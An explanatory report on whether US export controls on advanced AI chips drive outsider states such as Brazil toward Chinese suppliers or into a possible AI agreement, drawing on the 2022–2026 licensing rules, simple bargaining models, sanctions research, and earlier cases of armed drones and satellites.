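# Does withholding AI technology push countries toward rival blocs or into agreements?

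## What is being withheld, and from whom?

Technology denial means refusing, capping or delaying another country's access to a technology, whether by law or through a supplier's own policy. In artificial intelligence, the United States does this most, because American companies design most of the processors that train and run large AI models. China is the main target. Since October 2022 the US government has required permits to sell the best of these processors to Chinese buyers, and it later extended some version of this requirement to dozens of other countries.

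How withholding AI technology affects outsiders is disputed. An outsider here is a state that belongs neither to the group controlling the technology nor to any agreement that group promotes. One view is that outsiders will accept conditions to get supply, so denial can bring them into an agreement. The opposing view is that they will buy from China instead, speed up the growth of China's industry, and gradually join a rival bloc, a group of states tied to a competing supplier by technology, finance or institutions.

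On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect requiring sellers to have an American licence to ship the most advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Brazil's government wants to buy an AI supercomputer for about R$1 billion and install it near the north-eastern city of Natal. Brazilian officials said the purchase would now depend on the White House, according to Folha's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026), because the main suppliers of the kind of machine in the tender are the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

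Nobody has refused Brazil anything so far. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the rule is a licensing requirement and not an embargo, and Washington may well grant a licence. But the Brazilian government has to plan for a possible refusal. It can apply and accept any conditions, buy Chinese hardware, or wait. It could also rent capacity from an American multinational, which could build a data centre in Brazil with less trouble than a Brazilian company because the rule exempts American-owned buyers, provided that US authorities receive monthly reports on the equipment. Renting would be a poor substitute for a government that wants the machine in order to depend less on foreigners.

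Two weeks after the rule, Machado da Costa (2026), in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*, reported that Serpro, the Brazilian state's data-processing company, had finished testing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and was negotiating its installation in federal systems. The dates don't fit well with the idea that the US rule pushed Brazil toward China, because a Chinese partner was already part of the AI plan that Brazil announced in August, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). The rule didn't delay the supercomputer either. The foundation running the tender suspended it on 29 October to rework the technical specifications, as Queiroz (2026) reported in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* before the rule existed. Governments often deal with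 both sides, and a Chinese purchase that follows an American restriction may have been coming anyway.

### Chips, rented chips and weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous number of simple multiplications needed to train and run a model. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the standard product, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese one. US rules grade these chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

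Cloud access means renting time on chips in someone else's data centre and using them over the internet. Until recently, this left a wide gap in the controls. A Chinese firm that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and a copy of them is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model. Some developers keep their weights private and sell only access to the model, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

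These forms of supply give the supplier different degrees of leverage over a customer. A cloud provider can cut off a client overnight. Chips already delivered keep working for years, so a government that sells them keeps leverage mostly through future orders, spare parts and software. A developer cannot take back weights it has published. A state deciding how far to rely on American technology therefore has reason to consider its form as well as its amount.

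### Where the supply chain narrows

Countries can withhold a technology only if it has few sellers, and several stages of AI chip production have few suppliers. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of machines for the finest patterns. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the advanced kind.

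A country cut off from Nvidia's chips can look for another designer. If that designer cannot use TSMC, it needs another manufacturer, which in turn needs machines that ASML may not be free to sell. Each substitute takes years to build and the shortages compound, which is why the United States controls chipmaking tools and memory as well as finished chips.

Most of these companies are not American, however, and a typical Nvidia server may reach its buyer without entering the United States. US export law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers a good made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American design software or American tools, so the rule covers practically every advanced chip. The law also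 applies to resale. Someone in Malaysia who resells a controlled chip to a buyer in a third country, or even to another buyer in Malaysia, may need American permission.

That permission is the export licence, which the exporter requests for a particular transaction from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department. The decision depends heavily on the review policy. Officials normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under "case-by-case review". The policy also affects how many firms apply. When the Bureau moved one class of chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more applications a year because firms would think it worth trying.

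According to the same document, the seller must certify that American customers will not face delays and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

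### Who has needed a licence since 2022

The controls began with China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau restricted advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment, and required a licence for any sale of the listed chips to a buyer in China. The controls first applied to countries other than China on 17 November 2023, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It also extended the requirement to more chips and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

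In the autumn of 2024, the Bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed foreign data centres that passed American vetting to receive chips under a standing approval. That December, the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing equipment, along with additional foreign direct product rules, all aimed at China's own chip industry.

The most ambitious step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. It also introduced a control on the weights of advanced closed models (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In practice, this roughly restored the controls of late 2023. The Bureau enforced the chip licence for three groups of countries and for firms headquartered in China or other states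 under a US arms embargo. Brazil and the four Southeast Asian states were in none of these groups.

During 2026, policy loosened for some buyers and tightened for others. On 15 January, the Bureau moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review for buyers in China, but a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. According to a law-firm note, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), guidance of 31 May confirmed that such subsidiaries needed licences, which the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had left unclear. In July, the UAE's government and a list of approved companies gained access to advanced chips without a licence, under the terms published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

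Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes several changes made by the November rule that affected Brazil. The rule added five countries to the list of destinations that need a licence. It formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also closed much of the cloud gap. A seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, while the largest training clusters hold more than 100,000 chips. Linked data centres count together, and operators already above the threshold have 90 days to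 obtain a licence.

The best chip that China itself can buy with a licence has not changed since January. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that it was still the H200 and that there had been few Chinese orders for it, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Slowing, sealing and recruiting

Arguments about whether these controls work often confuse aims that call for different policies. One aim is to slow a rival by reducing the computing power it can buy or build. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that new rules were meant to impair certain countries' ability to produce advanced chips. A third country's goodwill matters to this aim only indirectly, for instance if its orders help finance the rival's factories.

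A narrower aim is to prevent diversion, in which chips, or time on them, reach the rival through a third party. The Bureau gave this as the reason for the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying it wanted to keep buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Domestic politics probably played a part too, since The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips.

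Controls of this kind fall on countries that may have done nothing wrong. The rule assigns all five new countries an above-normal risk of diversion, yet Queiroz found that it names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of a Brazilian case. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) could only guess that the reason was the port of Pecém, where a data centre is planned for TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese. If that is right, Washington is objecting to a company that would use the site rather than to Brazil's government. Because the government has to infer why Brazil was listed, it will find it hard to know how to get the country removed.

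Recruiting a country into an agreement requires an offer with terms it can read and meet. This is usually called conditional access, where technology is supplied in return for commitments such as security rules or limits on dealings with a rival. The Diffusion Rule was partly an offer of this kind. Destinations willing to adopt certain safety and security measures would get the best American models and the large chip clusters needed to train them, according to the trade-law summary *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The UAE's treatment in July 2026 is a clearer example. The Bureau justified it partly by the country's commitment to effective export controls of its own, and kept the licence requirement for every Emirati company not on the approved list.

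The same event can count as success for one of these aims and failure for another. Suppose Brazil gives up on Nvidia and fills its data centre with Huawei chips. No American chips leak to China through Brazil, so the policy has prevented diversion, but it has failed to recruit Brazil. Its effect on the race with China is harder to judge, because Huawei gains a customer but exports chips that Chinese AI companies might have used.

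### What there would be to join

The agreement at issue in the wider debate would require more than a promise not to resell chips. Its members would accept shared limits on developing or using the most capable AI systems, follow common safety rules, and allow verification, for example through inspections of data centres or records of where large numbers of chips are. Withholding chips and models from non-members would be a way to encourage them to join and to keep the limits from being undercut outside the agreement.

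As far as is publicly known, no binding global agreement of this kind existed in early December 2026. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on computing power. The United States and China have made only limited agreements. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

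The evidence on outsiders comes almost entirely from American export policy, whose conditions mostly concern who may hold or use the hardware rather than what its owner may train on it. A state that promises to keep Nvidia chips away from Chinese companies gives up some business. Accepting a limit on its own AI systems, with inspectors to check, would be a larger concession, so its response to export conditions is only a rough guide to whether it would accept such a limit.

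## When would withholding technology win members, and when would it lose them?

Withholding technology can push some countries toward a rival bloc and others into an agreement. A state that loses access to American chips will compare what an agreement offers with what a rival offers, and those offers vary by country. A small model with invented numbers makes the comparison exact.

The outsider has three options. If it joins the agreement, it gets J, the value of membership minus the burden of its promises. If it takes the rival's offer, it gets R, which already accounts for going without the technology that the agreement's members withhold. If it stays neutral, it commits to nothing and buys wherever it can, which is worth N. Withholding technology from neutral states lowers N by d. The outsider joins only if J is at least as large as both R and N − d.

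Suppose N is 10, J is 8 and R is 6. With no penalty the state stays neutral, because 10 is more than 8. A penalty of 1 makes it poorer without changing its choice. Once the penalty passes 2, neutrality is worth less than membership and the state joins, which is the case supporters of denial have in mind.

If R rises to 8.5 and nothing else changes, a penalty above 1.5 makes neutrality worth less than the rival's offer, so the state joins the rival. No penalty, however heavy, can recruit the state, because J stays at 8 and R at 8.5. A state gives up neutrality when d is large enough, and then chooses the larger of J and R.

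A supplier facing a strong rival therefore has to raise J or lower R. It could lower R by punishing dealings with the rival more heavily than neutrality. If the extra punishment reduced R by 1, to 7.5, the agreement would again be the state's best option. But this only works if a country that has already lost access to chips has something else to lose, such as export markets or military help.

### A club with no rival

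The idea of recruiting members by penalizing non-members draws heavily on climate economics. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) addresses the problem that each country gains from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it makes its own. It proposes a club whose members keep a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, and it simulates the choices of 15 regions under different carbon prices and tariff rates.

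In one of his examples, the other rich countries are already in the club, the carbon price is $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off inside. Of that $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from the tariffs it would face as an outsider, and $36.7 billion comes from what it would gain as a member by taxing the remaining outsiders' goods. In the terms used above, the tariff lowers N − d and raises J by more than twice as much.

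Countries that withhold chips get little of this reward. Nordhaus chose tariffs because they benefit the countries that impose them, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. Sellers lose revenue when they refuse a sale. Members may get scarce chips sooner if outsiders get none, but that advantage disappears once supply meets demand.

His results are also discouraging for a demanding agreement. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton or less, a 2% tariff brought in nearly everyone, but at $100 a ton even 10% left some regions out. The higher price made the obligations far more expensive without increasing the penalty that a given tariff imposed on outsiders. An AI agreement with inspections and limits on members' own systems would face the same problem. If those terms lowered J for the outsider in the first example by another 3, from 8 to 5, the outsider would choose even the weak rival,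 at 6.

Nordhaus's simulations allowed for only one club, partly because testing every possible set of rival clubs would have meant about a trillion combinations instead of 32,768. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. These simplifications are reasonable for climate policy, where there is no competing club of polluters, but they leave out what opponents of chip denial worry about. Chips do suit a club better than carbon in one respect. A small climate club can impose only a small penalty because few countries levy the tariff, whereas American export law covers practically every advanced chip, so the penalty can be large before anyone has joined.

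### A rival that grows with each customer

So far R has been fixed, but it can rise as the rival gains customers, because the rival can spread its design costs over more sales and more programmers will write software for its products. Suppose each new customer raises R by 0.5. Five new customers would raise R from 6 to 8.5, and a state that values membership at 8, which would have joined when R was 6, would now prefer the rival.

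A penalty can therefore be too large. Suppose six states each value neutrality at 10 (N) and joining the rival at 6 (R). One values membership at 8 and the other five at 5. With a penalty of 3, neutrality is worth 7, so the five stay neutral and the sixth becomes a member. With a penalty of 5, neutrality is worth 5, so the five join the rival. That raises R to 8.5, so the sixth state joins the rival too, and the larger penalty wins no members.

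The effect can also work against the rival. When the United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using Huawei's equipment for 5G mobile networks, each refusal hurt Huawei by more than the lost sale because, as the IMF (2026) explains, a telecommunications technology becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it. Chips share this property to some extent, mainly through software. But a chipmaker that already has more orders than it can fill gains little from one more foreign buyer, and a supplier with a home market as large as China's may gain little from a small country's orders. For many outsiders, the true figure could be well below 0.5.

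Denial can improve the rival's offer more directly, by creating an opening for other sellers. In *Busted Sanctions*, Early examined more than 60 years of American economic sanctions and concluded that they failed mainly because third countries undercut them. Some traded with the target, mostly for profit, since markets that American firms have to leave are lucrative. Others gave the target aid because they wanted the sanctions to fail. Early argues that governments prefer trade, the profitable method, where they can use it. The United Arab Emirates and Turkey both helped Iran get around sanctions, even though the Emirates had been a close American military partner since 1994 and Turkey is a NATO ally. In a summary of his findings, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early wrote that sanctions rarely succeed when the target gets significant support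 from third countries.

His theory only partly applies to AI chips. A trader in Dubai could turn to any number of countries for many of the goods Iran wanted, but few companies make advanced AI chips. An outsider cut off from Nvidia can look for smuggled Nvidia chips, which reduce d by weakening the penalty, or for backfill, a rival supplier's replacement for the withheld goods, which raises R. Smuggling weakens the policy without pushing the country into anyone's bloc. Large-scale backfill requires a rival that has chips to spare or cares enough about the politics to export chips it could use at home.

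### The fear of a later cut-off

A state deciding whether to join also has to consider whether the supplier might cut it off later, after it has built its data centres around American chips. Suppose it puts that risk at 25% and would lose 10 if it happened. The expected loss is 2.5, which lowers J from 8 to 5.5. The weak rival's offer, worth 6, is now better, and a penalty above 4 would make the state accept it. The state would still join if the risk were no higher than 20%.

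The rival may be unreliable too. A 10% risk of the same loss would lower R to 5 and make membership the better choice again. An outsider can therefore prefer membership without trusting Washington completely, as long as it trusts Washington enough compared with Beijing.

A threat to withhold chips works only if outsiders believe it, and a government earns that belief partly by cutting countries off. Each cutoff also gives existing members reason to think they are more likely to be cut off themselves. A supplier can reduce this effect by punishing only clear breaches of published terms, but changing the terms at short notice strengthens it.

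*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) models a related problem, economic sanctions. The country imposing sanctions (the sender) and its target both consider future disputes as well as the immediate cost of breaking off trade. Expecting many conflicts makes the sender more willing to use sanctions but the target less willing to give way, because a concession today would weaken the target in the next dispute. Drezner (1999) developed this into a book, *The sanctions paradox*. The paradox is that governments are most eager to coerce their adversaries but get larger concessions from their friends.

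If that applies here, withholding technology should recruit states that already get on well with the United States, and should work worst on those that would be hardest to attract to an agreement by other means. But Drezner's model has only two players, so a third country that offers replacements appears in it only as something that makes the break in trade less harmful to the target. The model can explain why a target refuses, but it can't be used to predict whether the target then joins a rival bloc or simply puts up with the loss.

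A government can impose a large penalty when it controls a part of the economy that others cannot easily avoid. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for governments' use of such control. Chip production fits their description well because it depends on a handful of indispensable firms. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains how this control can weaken if other countries expect the government to use it.

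Their model has one dominant country, the hegemon, which supplies an input such as financial services and can demand money or political concessions in return for access. A foreign firm accepts if access, after meeting the demand, is worth at least as much to it as going without. The hegemon therefore demands the whole difference, which leaves the firm no better off than if it had refused. Other governments anticipate this, and in the simplest version of the model each of them blocks the hegemon's service completely and subsidises a domestic one. The hegemon then loses its leverage, and every country is worse off than if no country could coerce others.

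The hegemon can do better by committing to take only a small, fixed share of what access is worth. Other countries then keep using its service, and both sides gain. A binding assurance of continued chip supply would play a similar role.

The complete break follows from the assumption that the hegemon takes everything it can. In the general version of the model, Clayton and colleagues find a tendency toward separation but not a complete break. A more serious problem here is that each country in the model can fall back on a domestic alternative, whereas most outsiders could not build an advanced chip industry at any price they would consider. The model also has only one hegemon, so it is a theory of indigenization, the replacement of foreign technology with domestic products, and does not address rival blocs.

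One of its results applies to rivals all the same. If a country gets a share ω of its imports of some input from the hegemon, losing that supply multiplies the cost of those imports by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)),

where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. When switching is hard, with σ at 2, a hegemon that controls 95% of the supply can raise the cost twentyfold, and one that controls 85% can raise it less than sevenfold. When switching is easier, with σ at 6, which the three economists use for goods in general, the figures are about 1.8 and 1.5. A rival that captured only a tenth of the market could thus remove a large part of the hegemon's leverage, provided that its product was good enough to use. For AI chips that proviso matters a great deal, because a processor that a country can buy but cannot run its software on is hardly an alternative.

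### Buying from both sides

In the model above, a country can join the agreement or accept the rival's offer, but not both. Many governments would rather hedge, keeping ties with competing powers to avoid depending on any one of them. An agreement's terms determine whether its members can do this.

Suppose the state again faces the strong rival, with R at 8.5, and that running some Chinese chips beside the American ones would add 1 to the value of membership. If the agreement allows this, J is 9 and any penalty above 1 is enough to make the state join. If an exclusivity clause forbids it, J stays at 8 and the state goes to the rival, becoming its full customer instead of a partial one.

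With the weak rival (R = 6), the state will join on exclusive terms if the penalty is above 2, and the rival sells it nothing. Allowing the state to buy from both sides would bring it in with a smaller penalty but would give the rival some sales it would not otherwise make. Exclusivity makes most sense for states without a good alternative and backfires with states that have one. A rival that refuses to sell to members has the same effect as an exclusivity clause, even if the agreement allows members to buy from both sides.

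*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two hegemons competing over countries that buy from both. Each hegemon can charge for access, but a country that loses access to one still has the other. In a simplified version, with numbers like those above, a country gets 10 from having both technologies, 8 from the American one alone and 6 from the Chinese one alone. Losing the American technology would leave it 4 worse off, so Washington can demand up to 4. Losing the Chinese technology would leave it 2 worse off, so Beijing can demand up to 2. The country keeps 4. If Chinese technology improves, so that it is worth 8.5 alone and 10.5 together with the American, Washington can demand only 2 and Beijing 2.5. The country then keeps 6, so it gains from the rivalry even if it never threatens to change sides.

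The same logic gives Washington a reason to weaken what China can offer. In the model, a hegemon can lower R by restricting the inputs it sells to its rival, which makes the rival's products more expensive for everyone else. Clayton and colleagues find that this is more attractive when the two sides' products are close substitutes. The chip controls on China are then also a way of competing for third countries, whatever their other purposes.

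But the rival in this model uses American and Chinese inputs in fixed proportions, so it cannot respond to a restriction by developing its own inputs. The model therefore leaves out indigenization, which is half of the argument against the controls. R could fall this year and rise later, and the model would not capture the rise. Neither hegemon can make its offer depend on the country rejecting the other's deal, although each can press the country to buy less from the other. The model is therefore more useful for understanding why states hedge than for judging a strict exclusivity clause.

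The Cold War, the last rivalry of this sort, provides some evidence on how contested countries behaved. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) compares countries' votes in the UN General Assembly with the aid they received from the United States and the Soviet Union, and with the estimated harm each power could have done them by cutting trade. To separate the effect of aid from its causes, the paper uses changes in aid to other countries in the same region. Doubling aid moved a neutral country's votes only about 1% of the way toward those of the average NATO member. Threats had the same effect when the country's dependence on trade with the United States grew by an amount equal to 5% of Mexico's current dependence.

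The largest payments went to countries over which the two powers had roughly equal leverage, and many non-aligned states took money from both. Governments give up much less by casting a UN vote than by letting in inspectors, so these estimates probably overstate how easily payments could buy membership in a strict AI agreement. Meyer and Wesseler also modeled how China would respond to the closure of the American aid agency, USAID. They estimate that China would reduce its own aid to most countries, because it could buy support for less without a competitor. Denying countries chips might have a similar result. A government cut off by the United States has less to bargain with in negotiations with China, and China's offer could become worse just when that government has to accept one.

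### Concessions that leave no record

Past denials are a biased sample for settling this question. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, pointed out that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so as soon as it is threatened. Most successes should therefore come before any sanctions begin, and the sanctions that governments do impose fall mainly on the targets least likely to give way.

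If a supplier threatens 100 states, 60 might concede at once, and ten of the other 40 might concede after the supplier carries out its threat. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions would then find a success rate of 25%, although 70% of the threatened states conceded. Early's cases have this bias, since a third country can undercut a sanction only after somebody has imposed it. Researchers have since assembled data on threats too. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites work by Bapat and colleagues (2013) that used one such dataset and found threats of severe costs far more effective than threats of milder ones.

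If a threat to withhold chips works, a ministry might quietly drop a Chinese contractor, or a data-centre company might change its customer list before it applies for a licence. Neither would appear in a list of refusals. But a state can concede early only if it knows what it is supposed to concede, and Brazil, for example, did not know.

Some failures are hidden too. A government that expects trouble getting technology may choose Huawei before it is denied anything, and a buyer that thinks it has no chance of getting a licence will not apply for one. Correcting only for hidden successes would therefore overstate how often withholding works. Avoiding both errors requires looking at how all outsiders behave when the risk of denial changes, including those that are never refused.

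### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that withholding technology wins members would be a state making a demanding commitment it had previously refused. A state that keeps buying Nvidia chips may only be doing what it did before. But if it cancels a Huawei contract or opens its data centres to inspection once the threat of losing access becomes believable, the threat probably contributed to that decision. The evidence would be stronger if states with poor alternatives gave way and states with good ones didn't, because general goodwill toward the United States would not produce that pattern. It would be strong evidence against this view if states stayed out despite having clear terms and no usable Chinese supply.

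The opposing view, that withholding technology pushes states toward China, would be supported if states that lose access turn to Chinese suppliers more than similar states that keep it. Timing alone proves little, as in Brazil's case. If both groups buy at the same rate, price or Chinese diplomacy is the better explanation. Joining a bloc should also involve more than a purchase, for instance long-term finance or political support that the state had not given before.

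States' choices after Washington lifts a restriction will be especially informative. Those that return to American suppliers as soon as they can were using Chinese chips as a stopgap. Others may keep using Chinese chips because they have trained their engineers on the new system or no longer trust American supply. In that case, denial has done lasting damage by raising R or lowering J.

Whether denying chips to other countries strengthens Huawei depends partly on where Huawei sells its own. If countries that lost American supply place a substantial share of its orders, or help pay for new factories, then driving them away has strengthened it. If Huawei sells almost everything in China, foreign customers cannot explain its progress. Nvidia's absence from the Chinese market might explain it, but that would be an effect of denying chips to China, and little evidence of what happens when they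 are denied to Brazil or Malaysia.

Fear of a later cut-off should be visible in countries that have full access. If their governments pay extra for a second supplier or a domestic system, and say they are doing so because they doubt American supply is reliable, the policy is reducing support for the agreement among states it never penalised.

Some outsiders will do none of these things. They will make do with older chips, rent what they can and postpone the decision, like the state in the first example when the penalty was only 1. Withholding technology would then have made these countries poorer without moving them toward either side. That result would count against both views, and researchers could easily miss it because a waiting government has no contract or treaty to announce.

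## What happened when drones, satellites and nuclear technology were withheld?

The United States has withheld technologies before, and other countries reacted very differently each time. Countries that could not buy American armed drones often bought Chinese ones. Some satellite buyers bought satellites without American parts from France, a US ally. Most governments that wanted plants for making bomb material could find no seller, and several gave up.

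### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms over a distance of more than 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. When the regime began in 1987, most drones were used as targets in missile tests or for short scouting missions, so the members grouped them with missiles. Two decades later the same rule covered the American Reaper, which can stay airborne for many hours, fire on targets and fly home. By early 2018 Washington had approved sales of armed drones only to Britain, Italy and France, as Horowitz and Schwartz noted in Good Authority, a politics site.

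China never joined the MTCR, but it says that it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below the limits of the strictest category. Chinese companies offered the Wing Loong and the CH-4, which resemble the American aircraft but cost much less and came with fewer conditions. A 2015 US policy required buyers to obey international law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people, and Washington could cut off parts and ammunition if they broke the rules.

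The Obama administration refused requests for armed or advanced unarmed drones from Jordan, Iraq and the UAE, and all three then bought armed drones from China. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese drones too. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counted 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 of which bought from China. In those years the United States exported armed drones only to France. An analyst interviewed for *The Drone Dealer* (Binder, 2021) said that countries wanting armed drones "only had one choice: China", which slightly overstates the case, since India got some from Israel.

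In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tracked which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to seek and obtain them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market. Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies in the year they first acquired the drones.

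This is good evidence that a rival supplier can undo a policy of denial, but weaker evidence that denial drove any country to China. The United States refused almost every country, so there are few others to compare them with, and some would have preferred cheap drones with few conditions anyway. The United States also refused democracies, few of which turned to Beijing. In terms of the model above, refusal made neutrality worse for every country, but China's offer appealed only to some.

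Washington first loosened its policy significantly in July 2020, when the Trump administration reinterpreted the MTCR so that drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, fell into a less restricted category. It acted alone because the regime works by consensus and other members might not have agreed to new rules. Within months it told Congress of planned sales to Taiwan and the UAE. In September 2025 Washington went further and began to review large drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

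By 2020 the UAE had owned Chinese armed drones for years but still wanted American ones. Other customers were unhappy with theirs. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, and a US inspector general reported that year that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully ready for missions. These buyers seem to have treated Chinese drones as a stopgap. All of them remained American security partners, although *China's Drone Diplomacy*, a book chapter, notes that Beijing tied some sales to wider cooperation.

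Washington permanently lost control over who has armed drones. New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate Authoritarian Regimes Profit* describes how Turkey and Iran also entered the market. Turkish drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020. Serbia and Pakistan have said they will use their purchases from China to start their own programmes. A country that the United States refuses today has more alternative suppliers than Jordan had.

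American AI chips would be much harder to replace than American drones. China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. That is about 22 a year, while a single large AI data centre can need tens of thousands of chips. Chinese companies could also build drones without anything like the ASML lithography machines used to make advanced chips. Quality matters more for chips too, because a second-rate chip makes every hour of computing more expensive, while a second-rate drone is good enough against insurgents who have no air defences.

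### Satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite made by the American company Loral. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, and Loral joined the committee investigating the failure. Another American company, Hughes, had allegedly given similar help after an earlier failure. Advice about rockets could also help China build missiles, so US authorities fined both companies heavily and Congress moved commercial satellites to the US Munitions List. From 1999 this put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons.

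Congress was worried about China, but ITAR also affected other countries. Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress* explains that any foreign product containing a controlled American part became subject to the same rules. A French satellite with such a part, for example, could not be launched on a Chinese rocket.

Europe already had capable satellite makers. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space, and later its successor Thales Alenia Space, advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no controlled American parts. The Indonesian operator Indosat ordered one, Palapa-D, and planned to launch it on a Chinese rocket, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). In the same article, an executive of Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, said the company used to buy a lot of American material but had cut back because of unacceptable delays in getting licences.

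American companies' share of the world market for making satellites fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. An article in The Space Review reported that Alcatel's share roughly doubled, from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, and put American manufacturers' losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, mostly because of ITAR. In a survey led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, companies across the space industry said that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, though companies that wanted looser rules had an obvious reason to give high figures.

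How much of the fall the controls caused has been disputed from the start. Via Satellite (2000) reported that the controls were definitely hurting American firms and that buyers thought these firms were harder to buy from, but that it was perhaps impossible to say how much of the lost share was due to the controls. Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that people who blame ITAR have misread the figures. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Many of the satellites behind the 63% were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. The first ITAR-free satellite was not launched until April 2005, so sales of ITAR-free satellites can explain almost none of a fall measured from 2002 to 2005.

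Other buyers chose an ordinary European satellite to avoid American paperwork. But the industry also suffered from the collapse of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the bankruptcies of the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar around that time. Hoffner's strongest evidence against lasting harm is that American companies had 69% of the market in 2013, more than before the 1999 change, with the controls still in force. He concedes that the share might have been even higher without ITAR. American firms probably lost some orders because of the controls, but the controls didn't do the lasting harm that the industry feared.

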